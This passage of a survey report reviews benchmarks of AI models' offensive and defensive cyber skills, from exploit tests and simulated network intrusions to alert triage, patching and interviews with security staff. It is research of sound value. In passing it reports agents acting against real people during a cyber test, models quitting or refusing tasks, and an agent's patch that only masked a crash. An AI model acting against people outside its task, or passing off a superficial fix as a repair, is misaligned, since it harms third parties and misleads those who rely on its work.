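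*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers more of the process. In its 920 tasks, the agent has to find a flaw in the code, trigger it and then write a fix. Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the projects, which have a median of about 613,000 lines of code.

CVE-Bench and BountyBench are much smaller, with 40 tasks each, and focus on web applications. CVE-Bench uses published vulnerabilities and originally reported that the best agents could exploit up to 13% of them. BountyBench uses flaws that companies paid rewards for, and scores detecting, exploiting and fixing a flaw as separate tasks. Both descriptions come from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). The 13% figure is from an earlier generation of models and doesn't show how well current ones perform.

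ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a flaw that crashes a program into an attack. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary software, 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system, and 185 involve V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an exploit that lets it run code with privileges it shouldn't have. To prove that the exploit works, the agent must retrieve a flag that only such code could read. A separate AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

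In May 2026, with the software's standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). Wang, Schiller and colleagues found that turning the defences on reduced success rates substantially, though some exploits still worked. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is more than double the best score from May, if the conditions were the same.

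Lee and Brumley object to scoring exploits as pass or fail because it hides how far an unsuccessful attempt got. Their benchmark, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in V8 and sets up to 16 milestones for each. An agent reaches the lowest milestones by running the faulty code and the next ones by triggering the flaw. It must then gain limited control inside V8's sandbox, which is meant to contain the damage, and after that control outside it. The highest milestone is running the attacker's own code. The agent gets the software's fix, which shows where the flaw was, but no input that triggers it. All of V8's usual defences stay on.

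A program scores the agent's submissions without an AI judge. For many milestones, it creates a new random value and checks whether the submission can retrieve it, so a model can't pass by claiming to have succeeded or by repeating a value from an earlier attempt.

Lee and Brumley found that the eight public models they tested routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. In the main version of the test, none of them managed to run its own code. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws.

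A model can get a respectable-looking overall score on the benchmark without ever completing an exploit. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 reached the highest milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

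The original ExploitBench is now saturated, with OpenAI reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze. Contamination may explain part of the gap, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. In either case, the lower score is a better estimate of how the model would perform on a recently disclosed flaw.

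It is also unclear whether the 100% refers to all 41 flaws. MindFort, a company that sells security tools, describes the test that GPT-6 Astra saturated as having 20 flaws. The 100% and Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41 may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

### Simulated networks

Breaking into a company usually takes many steps across several computers. AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can do this. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and, to finish, has to complete a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

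In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in a section of ordinary office IT, so AISI could not draw a conclusion about its ability to attack the industrial part. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished both ranges in May 2026.

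| Results published | Model | Range | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
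| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so chance alone could explain the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones. The trend across models is clearer. By July, four publicly released models from closed developers had finished the range, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

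The Last Ones is an easier target than most companies. Its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. It has no defenders or defensive tools, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that a model that finishes it can attack small, weakly defended networks after someone has given it access.

### Zero Energy

AISI built the Zero Energy range to be harder. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether models can find and use a route into a carefully reviewed network where nobody has planted one. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

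Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for the network. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the company's research systems but gave it no advice on how. The model succeeded if it recovered a specific secret that only an attacker with that control should be able to get.

Neither Astra model failed in any run that it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

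GPT-6.2 Astra was also much quicker than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some news reports contrasted this with the five months AISI had spent making the range, which, as Thesis9 notes, compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it.

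AISI also saw new behaviour from the two Astra models in its ranges, where they formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, ran experiments to test them, and built their own tools. This matters for interpreting the result because a model can't solve a range with no planted route just by recognising a standard exercise.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a live company:

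- The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems watched for intruders and responded to them.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into other machines to reach.

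The mistake means the test didn't really begin outside the company. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the models in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold but no login details. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Until then, the result is better evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can get in.

Other conditions could have made the attack easier or harder. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search, but also fewer possible weaknesses to exploit and no employees to deceive.

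The models also had no internet access. AISI had tightened its controls after agents with internet access took action against real people during a cyber test, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A real attacker could look up documentation and download tools, so this precaution may have limited the models' performance.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than the range required. That seems right about the models' abilities, but the success rate isn't necessarily a floor for attacks on real companies. A company with good defenders might stop a model that succeeds every time on a network no one is monitoring.

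### What 12 out of 12 means

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs might still fail sometimes. If the runs are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². If *p* were 90%, the model would succeed in all 12 runs about 28% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in ten. If *p* were 50%, the model would succeed in all 12 runs in only about one of every 4,000 sets of 12 runs.

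A standard 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* that are so low that a result this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is therefore the value for which

*p*¹² = 0.025

which gives *p* ≈ 0.735, or about 74%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 gives about 72% by the same method. The runs therefore provide no real evidence that one model is more reliable than the other, although GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly faster. (A one-sided version of the calculation, which puts the whole 5% at the lower end, gives 78% for 12 out of 12.)

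By the same arithmetic, a model that failed all 12 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%.

The 74% applies only to further runs by the same model on Zero Energy, with the same prompt, budget and configuration mistake. AISI ran the test 12 times on that one network, and more runs there would not show how often the model would succeed on other networks, such as a hospital's or a bank's. To estimate how often the model could break into companies of a certain kind, AISI would need to test it on a representative sample of their networks.

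### Products in use today

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, uses real products as targets. In its FrontierCyber benchmark, the model gets current software or hardware and a specific security goal. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw, so the model may have to find a zero-day.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests, so they are not fully independent. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system and another in a popular browser. For the browser test, Irregular switched off one of the barriers an attacker would normally also have to get past.

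| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance, and they didn't predict the models' results very accurately. GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. The labels are therefore not a reliable guide to which classes of target a model is ready for. Still, neither model solved any Elite challenges, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

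AISI also considered Zero Energy hardened, yet GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. The results are compatible because the two organisations were testing different things. A network has many parts, and an attacker needs only one combination of weaknesses, whereas a FrontierCyber challenge may involve a single well-defended product. The meaning of "hardened" matters because OpenAI uses the word in defining Critical, its highest level of cyber risk.

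Irregular also ran two sets of tests on targets it had designed. CyScenarioBench has 10 long attack scenarios in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other set, Atomic Challenges, has 22 shorter tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on its network attack and vulnerability research tasks, so those tasks can no longer measure improvement.

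GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51% on the third part of Atomic Challenges, which tests evasion, or getting past defences without being detected. Zero Energy tested this skill least, because nobody was watching the network. The number of tasks is small, but the result is a reason to doubt that progress on unattended ranges carries over fully to networks with an active security team.

### Budgets, attempts and scaffolds

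A model may fail a test because it can't do the task, or because the testers stopped it too early. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds around 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, another ten points would require a budget of about 180 million tokens. Large budgets are therefore expensive across a whole benchmark, but a single attempt can be cheap: AISI's runs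 with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

A small token budget distorts results most on difficult tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take to do it. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported a failure every time. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

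The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. With the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper. A 60% faster growth rate would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months.

Testers can also limit time or the number of turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning followed by one use of a tool. ExploitGym has a two-hour limit, while ExploitBench allows 300 turns. Lee and Brumley prefer turns because a time limit penalises a model whose hosting service is slow. They note that the number of turns in ExploitGym varied about eightfold between models.

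Slow services probably account for only part of that difference. In the ExploitGym results, the models averaged between 2.1 and 5.4 calls per minute, less than a threefold difference. Much of the rest came from agents that stopped early. Claude Opus 4.7 worked for an average of only 14 minutes per task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Opus 4.7 may have given up or declined the tasks, so its low score is poor evidence that it was worse at hacking than Opus 4.6.

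Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. The average is more relevant to a company that wants a dependable tool for authorised testing, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

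Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This can be far higher than the cost of a successful attempt. In the ExploitGym tests, the tasks GPT-5.5 solved cost about $23 each, but the average across all 898 tasks, including the 778 it failed, was about $35. The total was around $31,000 for 120 exploits, or nearly $260 each. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives about $420. A better model can therefore be cheaper per success even if each attempt costs more.

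The scaffold has a less predictable effect. Lee and Brumley tested models with the same basic tools, then with coaching during the attempt, and then with the model developer's own command-line software. GPT-5.5 reached the highest milestone on one flaw with OpenAI's software but fell just short with the basic tools. Coaching helped some models and made others worse. Lee and Brumley concluded that coaching and the developer's software could save time and money, but that lacking them wasn't why the public models failed to produce a working exploit. That conclusion applies to the models of May 2026 and to one difficult type of target.

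Even with a generous budget, a failure doesn't show which ability the model lacks. A model that gets stuck halfway through The Last Ones may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. AISI says it can't tell which from its records of how far each model got. This matters for forecasting because a better scaffold might fix poor planning without any change to the model.

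GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy therefore show that it did much worse than the Astra models in AISI's set-up, but not that it could not complete the range. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. To find out, testers would have to keep raising the token budget until extra tokens stopped helping. AISI is now trying to work out how large that budget needs to be for each kind of test.

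## How are models tested on defensive work?

In defensive tests, models judge alerts, reconstruct attacks from logs, or repair flawed code. The best models of 2026 score above 90% on one well-known investigation exercise made up of a series of specific questions. There is much less evidence that they can decide for themselves whether an alert deserves attention. When repairing code, the leading agents nearly always block the input that first triggered the flaw, but many of their fixes fail on a close variant of that input or change how the program behaves.

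### Why defence is harder to score

An investigation is harder to mark than a CTF, where a program can check the flag instantly. An investigation usually ends in a judgement, such as "someone took over this account on Tuesday after a phishing email", which two good analysts may word differently and reach by different routes. The evidence may be one sign-in record, one email and one network connection, each in a different log among thousands of unrelated entries. To mark an answer, a test designer needs to know everything the attacker did. Nobody knows that for certain on a real network, so most designers stage the attacks themselves.

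Some tests also include cases where there is no attack to find. AuditBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), has 51 scenarios, 15 of which contain only ordinary activity. In the alert-triage task on its public log data, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both recognised all five attacks. However, of the 145 chunks of ordinary activity, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 (8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 116 (80%). The two models would have scored the same if the task had included only attacks. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

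### Questions about evidence the model already has

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives the model evidence and multiple-choice questions about it, so a program can mark the answers. The first part has 609 questions about malicious Windows programs. The researchers, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, ran these programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that records what a program does. A language model drafted the questions from the recordings, and security experts checked and edited every one. The second part has 588 questions about 45 threat-intelligence reports. Unlike the knowledge questions in CTIBench, these come with the source document, and the model often has to infer something that the report doesn't state.

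A question can have several right options, and a model gets credit only for choosing all of them and nothing else. If A, C and D are right, a model that chooses A and C scores zero. (The researchers also report a partial-credit score, on which that answer would earn two thirds.)

This rule makes guessing almost useless. Suppose a guesser faces nine options, picks a number from one to nine at random, and then selects that many options at random. If the question has *K* right options, the chance of an exact match is

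1/9 × 1/C(9, *K*)

where C(9, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* options out of nine. The chance is 1 in 81 when one option is right and 1 in 324 when two are. Averaged over the malware questions, it comes to about 0.63%. The threat-intelligence questions have six options, and the same method gives about 1.7%.

A guesser would score higher by always choosing exactly one option. About 39% of the malware questions have a single right option, so this strategy would score 4.3% on them. For the threat-intelligence half, Deason and colleagues give an upper figure of 2.9%, for a guesser who always chooses two options. But 201 of the 588 questions in that half have a single right option, so always choosing one would score 5.7%.

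The models scored well above all of these figures, with 23% to 34% on malware and 43% to 53% on the threat reports, which they were given as images of pages. They scored 5 to 10 points higher when given the reports as text. These results are dated, since the models predate Claude 4 and GPT-5. In October 2025, the researchers corrected the results originally published in September, after Microsoft staff found a bug in the malware benchmark's code.

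### Finding the evidence

In ExCyTIn-Bench, the agent has to search the logs itself. Wu and colleagues staged eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. Each attack copies a real one, such as a 2021 ransomware campaign. The logs fill 57 tables, cover 44 days, and also include simulated everyday activity.

The researchers then drew a graph of each incident. Some points are alerts, and the others are the things that alerts mention, such as accounts, computers and internet addresses. A line joins each alert to everything it mentions. Analysts often follow these connections, going from an alert to an account and then to another alert that mentions the same account.

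To make a question, software picks two alerts from the graph. A language model then writes the question, using the first alert and two of the things mentioned in it as background. The answer is something connected to the second alert, such as an account's ID. The shortest path between the two alerts serves as the reference solution, and finding points along it earns partial credit. This method produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test.

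The agent has up to 25 turns to query the database and submit an answer, and it isn't told how the tables are laid out. The partial credits described earlier add up, so an agent that gets the final answer wrong but includes the last two clues in its submission earns 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56. On a long path, an agent could earn almost 0.67 without reaching the answer. An average score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the agent answered 60% of the questions correctly.

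GPT-4o averaged 0.293. The best models in the published results, both from late 2025, were Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.606 and GPT-5.1 at 0.582. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues changed what the database contained, and GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both raw logs and alerts, 0.213 without the alerts, and 0.459 with only the alerts. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from sifting through irrelevant records. Because the questions come from alerts, the benchmark doesn't measure how well an agent would trace an intruder who set none off.

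Giving GPT-4o the logs for all 44 days, instead of those for a single attack, lowered its score only slightly, to 0.248. But the questions often include the time of an event, which narrows the search, and an analyst starting from a vague suspicion wouldn't have that information.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports scores for models released in 2026 on an older exercise, Boss of the SOC (BOTS). Splunk, which makes log-search software, published it as a contest for people. It has 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. The agent gets a hint after each wrong answer, which reduces the points it earns if it later answers correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4%.

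The exercise has been public since 2017, however, and contamination clearly affects the results. When Kassianik and colleagues took away the tools, some models still answered a substantial share of the questions, which they could hardly have done except from memory. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agents also received findings from earlier questions as background. The scores are therefore good evidence that current models can follow up an investigation that is under way, but weaker evidence that they could start one.

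Kassianik and colleagues also argue that extra spending helps less in defence than in attack. Doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its BOTS score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. On the CTF puzzles in Cybench, the same model improved from 76.1% to 86.4% when its budget rose from $0.80 to $2.10. The two comparisons cover different price ranges, so the Cybench score might also have levelled off above $2.10. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 needed only 603 tool calls for the whole BOTS run, compared with 4,450 for DeepSeek v4 Flash on the smaller budget. This supports the researchers' view that choosing good searches matters more than making many.

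Safeguards were on in these tests, and the models refused attack tasks far more often than defensive ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at Cybench attack puzzles but none of the 93 attempts at BOTS defensive questions. Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt, and refusals affected 5 of its BOTS attempts. A model that scores close to zero on an attack benchmark could therefore still give a defender useful help.

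### Deciding whether there is an attack

In ALERT-BENCH, the agent has to find out whether something happened, which it already knows in ExCyTIn-Bench and BOTS. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes how the benchmark's makers replayed four days of recorded logs through a working alert system and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. The agent has to escalate or dismiss each alert in the sample.

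The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest design, with at most three searches and no review, did best, missing 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst design missed 70.2%.

Much of the problem was deciding when to stop investigating. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may just mean the agent looked in the wrong place. Having the agent review its own decision didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

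The researchers then built AIDA, a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third makes the final judgement, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to a human analyst, and the published rates imply that only about a dozen of those were harmless.

This result is less impressive than it looks because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about failed web requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Someone who escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, without investigating anything. The agents had no advance information about this pattern, and the five simpler designs evidently didn't detect it. But the researchers designed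 AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts, so its score needs to be confirmed on a different set of attacks.

SIABench, from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), also includes alert triage. Each alert comes with a selected file of network traffic, so the agent doesn't have to work out where in the organisation's logs to look. The agent can examine the file with security tools.

### How much the model has to do

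| Test | Question | Evidence | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | Given, with options | Given | No search to stop |
| AuditBench | Given | Given, in chunks | No search to stop |
| BOTS | Given, often with earlier findings | Agent searches | Agent decides, within a budget |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Given, with a starting alert | Agent searches | Agent decides, within 25 turns |
| ALERT-BENCH | Always "escalate or dismiss?" | Agent searches | Agent decides, within a limit on searches |

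None of these tests lets the agent choose the question. A 2026 benchmark by Chona and colleagues comes closer by giving the agent raw Windows logs, with no hints, and requiring it to find the times of any malicious events. According to an updated version of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), current frontier models "fail badly" at this.

By contrast, *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) breaks the search for intruders into a fixed workflow of 30 tasks. In its tests, models did better with this structure than with open-ended reasoning. A security operations center may therefore get more from a model by giving it a written procedure than by letting it decide how to search the logs.

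Tests of digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers after an incident, are at an earlier stage. In April 2025, *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) called the lack of standard evaluations a critical gap. Several evaluations have appeared since, including *AutoDFBench 1.0* (2025), which tests both forensic tools and model-written code.

*SecRespond* (2026) comes closer to testing the whole job. The agent examines a snapshot of a compromised computer's disk, then writes a report on what happened and how to repair the damage. *SecRespond* marks the report against a list of checkpoints, each tied to a particular skill. Checkpoints allow for differences in wording and give credit for partly correct accounts. However, any such checklist rewards long reports that mention everything, unless the marking also deducts points for false findings.

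### Checking a repair

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests, including spotting malicious messages and websites, answering threat-intelligence questions, and finding and fixing vulnerable code. It scores fixes by how closely a model's code resembles the developers' corrected version, which is a poor way to score repairs. Returning the vulnerable code unchanged scored 83.2, higher than the best model's 80.2. A security fix often changes only a line or two, so the unfixed code is already almost identical to the fixed code. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may not suit small changes.

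The overall DefenderBench score also needs careful interpretation, because two of the eight tests are simulated attacks on a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 81.7, while GPT-4o scored 69.5. On the other six tests, they averaged 75.5 and 73.9, so nearly all of Claude's lead came from the attack tests.

A tester has to run the program to find out whether a repair works. The tester first retries the original exploit, or at least the input that triggered the flaw. But deleting the faulty feature would pass that check, so the tester must also confirm that the program still works as intended.

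The largest trial of automatic repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the scored projects contained 63 planted flaws, most of them written by hand so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. A patch was worth up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two. The organisers tested each patch against the flaw-triggering inputs found by all the teams.

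Team Atlanta won with its system Atlantis, ahead of Trail of Bits with Buttercup and Theori with RoboDuck. The scoring penalized mistakes lightly, so a system that was wrong in half its submissions on a project lost only 6% of its points there. A volunteer maintainer who has to read all those submissions might judge such a system more harshly.

Researchers have since used the competition's material to study repairing flaws separately from finding them. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) gives the system the source code, a working demonstration of the flaw and tests for the program's normal functions. This makes it easier to see what goes wrong in a repair, but it doesn't test whether the system can find the flaw.

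A bad patch can go undetected even when evaluators rerun the exploit and the program's own tests. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes passed data in the wrong form to the part that runs the program, which then crashed. An AI agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the reported crash but left the compiler's mistake in place. A similar operation could still cause an invalid memory read, and some harmless programs would silently produce wrong results.

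Shen and colleagues therefore checked patches more thoroughly. For each flaw, they generated further inputs that caused the same crash, typically a few dozen. They also generated harmless inputs and compared the patched program's output with that of a version they had repaired by hand. A patch counted as a solution only if it blocked every crashing input, handled the harmless ones correctly and passed the project's own tests.

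| Agent | Blocks the original input | Blocks all the crashing inputs | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

The three competition systems used newer models here than in the final, and Atlantis had a budget of $20 per task instead of $5, so the table doesn't replicate the competition. It does show that general-purpose coding agents can now match or beat systems built for this work.

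Repair tests are at risk of contamination because developers publish their fixes, which models may have seen in training. On an older benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' own, compared with 11% when the same models worked without tools or access to the full code. They interpret this as a sign of memorisation. However, an agent that can see more of the code may also be more likely to find the obvious fix, which could explain some of the similarity. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised patch would no longer fit.

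Shen and colleagues deliberately made PatchBench's 213 tasks harder than average by choosing flaws where the right place for the fix is not among the functions listed in the crash report, so 59% is probably too low an estimate for vulnerabilities in general. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents they tested, and raising the spending limit as much as fivefold made little difference.

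## What do security staff report about language models?

Security staff say they use language models mainly to write, summarise, look things up and draft code. Most don't want a model to decide on its own whether an attack is under way. These accounts come from interviews, online forums and opinion surveys.

### How researchers turn talk into findings

Interviewers usually pick people who have the experience they want to learn about, a method called purposive sampling. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study of software practitioners, researchers chose people from a mix of industries and job roles, and asked early participants to recommend others. A sample like this can capture a wide range of views from a few people, but it can't show how common each view is in the profession. The samples are often small. Lindstrom (2026) interviewed 11 cybersecurity specialists, and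 Slavova and Zhauniarovich, in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, interviewed 15 people at one large financial organisation.

Thurner and colleagues recruited 25 people who worked in a security operations centre (SOC) and had used language models. They found ten through their own contacts, nine through LinkedIn and six through recommendations. They turned away three volunteers who had never used a language model and one who didn't work in a SOC. The participants came from 17 organisations and were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to test its defences. Because the study only accepted people who had used a language model, it can't show what share of SOC staff use them.

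The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer covered the same topics with everyone but could follow up on interesting answers. They took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses of language models on an online whiteboard and arranged them on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew their ideal workflow and argued against their own design. The interviewer waited until after these exercises to introduce five risks, such as made-up answers and over-reliance, and ask how serious each one was.

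Researchers then use thematic coding, labelling passages by topic or opinion to find patterns. For example, an engineer describing alert triage said the hard part was "making these data sources accessible to LLMs". The researchers labelled the use as triage and the difficulty as interoperability. Two of them coded every interview separately, then compared labels and settled their disagreements. The team stopped recruiting after interviews 19 to 25 produced no substantial new themes.

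Researchers often report how well coders agreed before any discussion. Simple percentages can mislead, because two people who label almost everything "irrelevant" will agree most of the time even if they pick the exceptions at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

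Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, used kappa in a study of Reddit discussions. They had a language model sort threads into relevant and irrelevant, and one researcher checked 100 of its decisions. The model had kept two irrelevant threads and missed no relevant ones. If the researcher considered 6 of the 100 threads relevant, and the model kept those 6 and 2 others, the observed agreement would be 0.98. The chance agreement would be 0.06 × 0.08 for "relevant" plus 0.94 × 0.92 for "irrelevant", or about 0.87. Kappa would then be (0.98 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.85.

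Nath and colleagues report a kappa of 0.96, which is what the formula gives if about half of the threads are relevant. But only about 6% of the threads in their collection were relevant, so kappa for a random sample should have been closer to 0.85. Either value indicates good agreement, and the researchers also checked by hand every thread the model kept.

Two people labeled the posts in batches of 50, refining their definitions until their agreement on every label reached at least 0.8 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. This took eight rounds. One person then labeled the remaining 1,278 posts. High agreement shows that the definitions are clear enough for two people to apply consistently, but not that the posts are true.

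Thurner and colleagues chose not to calculate an agreement coefficient because they regard coding as interpretation, which improves through discussion. They published their list of codes but kept the transcripts private to protect participants. Outsiders therefore can't check how often the two coders initially disagreed.

### What SOC staff told interviewers

Thurner and colleagues identified 15 uses and sorted them into six groups. The table gives the main ones.

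| Group | Uses | What participants said |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Building tools, writing the rules that trigger alerts | Helpful for a first draft, but models lacked knowledge of particular products and customers |
| Incident detection | Spotting unusual activity in logs, recognising phishing | Log monitoring seemed hard to achieve; one SOC was pleased with its phishing tool |
| Incident analysis | Triage, malware analysis, searching for hidden intruders | Most wanted assistance and not automation |
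| Incident response | Planning, taking action, writing reports | Reports were a good use; opinions on automatic action were split |
| Communication | Drafting summaries for executives and customers | Already works, but the benefit is modest |
| Knowledge | Summarising threat intelligence, explaining unfamiliar systems, training new staff | Widely considered useful |

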